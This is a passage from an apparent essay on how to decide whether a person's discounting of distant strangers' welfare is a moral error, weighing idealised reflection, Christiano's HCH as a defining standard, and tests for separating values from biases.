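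The standard can still be useful if the idealised selves agree only roughly. Suppose that every reasonable way of idealising Hugh leads him to give distant strangers between half and full weight. The fifth he gives them now is then an error, though no exact figure is correct. But if the results range from a tenth to full weight, a fifth is one of the acceptable answers. Carlsmith makes a similar point about extreme cases. Hardly any of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if they disagree about much else.

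Carlsmith also thinks that people are free to reject their idealised selves. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey it. If that is right, ideal reflection can advise Hugh about distant strangers, but at some point he has to decide what to care about.

### When HCH is the standard

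The third option is to define the correct answer as whatever HCH returns. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. Other rulers could be too long or too short, but it made no sense to say that the bar was the wrong length. If HCH defines moral correctness in the same way, and a tree of Hughs gives distant strangers a weight of one fifth, then one fifth is the correct weight.

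Many mistakes would still be possible. Hugh could give a hasty answer that differs from HCH's, and an AI system trained to approximate HCH could get HCH's answer wrong. The definition could also fail to give a single answer, because Christiano's fixed-point argument allows several stable sets of answers. Distant strangers might count fully in one set and only a fifth as much in another.

But HCH itself could not be wrong about distant strangers, and neither could a tree built from somebody else. If Maria's tree gives those strangers full weight, the two trees define different standards. A mixed pool would define a third, and it would make no sense to ask whether the third contained less error than the others. Someone who objects that all three trees share a bias must appeal to moral facts, a better kind of reflection, or some other standard outside HCH.

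Christiano doesn't seem to have meant HCH in this strict sense. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he wanted a function that gives the "right" answer to any question. He wrote that it was far from clear what this answer is, and described an algorithm that "tries to find it anyway", which implies that the algorithm can fail. His later remark that HCH has plenty of problems also makes sense only if he was judging it by a standard other than HCH itself.

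### Telling a value from a bias

Favouring those close to you isn't always a mistake, even if everyone does it. Most parents would save their own child before a stranger's, and would be horrified by a drug that made them indifferent between the two. Irving and Askell add in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that some answers are correct only within a community. For example, in an experiment where one person entrusts money to another, returning at least half may be right in one place and not in another.

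Hugh might discount a distant child's pain either because he thinks it is less bad, or because he thinks it is equally bad but he has stronger duties to people he knows. The second view looks much more like a value. It also gives him less reason to discount the people near the waste store when he advises a whole country, unless he thinks countries have special duties to their present citizens.

He could then imagine changing places with a parent on another continent. If he accepts that this parent may put their own child before his, he is applying a principle that treats everyone alike. But if he expects them to count his child in full while he counts theirs at a fifth, he is probably just favouring himself. This test is close to Smith's advice to judge competing interests as a third person with no connection to either side would.

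Another test is whether Hugh would keep the discount after learning where it comes from. One of Carlsmith's characters, Betty, is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she learned that she mainly wanted to impress a friend. Hugh might likewise drop his discount on learning that he gives less weight to people whose faces he hasn't seen. However, explaining where a value comes from doesn't by itself refute it. Natural selection probably explains parents' love for their children too, and few parents would give up that love on learning this.

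Under the second standard, therefore, whether the discount is an error depends on whether people keep it once they understand where it came from. An experiment could test this by asking people how much distant strangers should count, explaining the likely causes of their answers, giving them time to think, and asking again. The result would be only a rough guide, since a few weeks of thought are far from ideal reflection. Street's argument also implies that the experiment couldn't settle the matter for a realist, because people might keep a false moral belief even after understanding its cause.

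The experiment might also divide people who had seemed to agree. Suppose everyone starts at 20% weight, and after the explanation half move to full weight while the other half stay at 20%. If further reflection wouldn't change their minds, the discount was an error for the first half but reflected a value held by the second. Averaging their new answers would give 60%, which none of them accepts.
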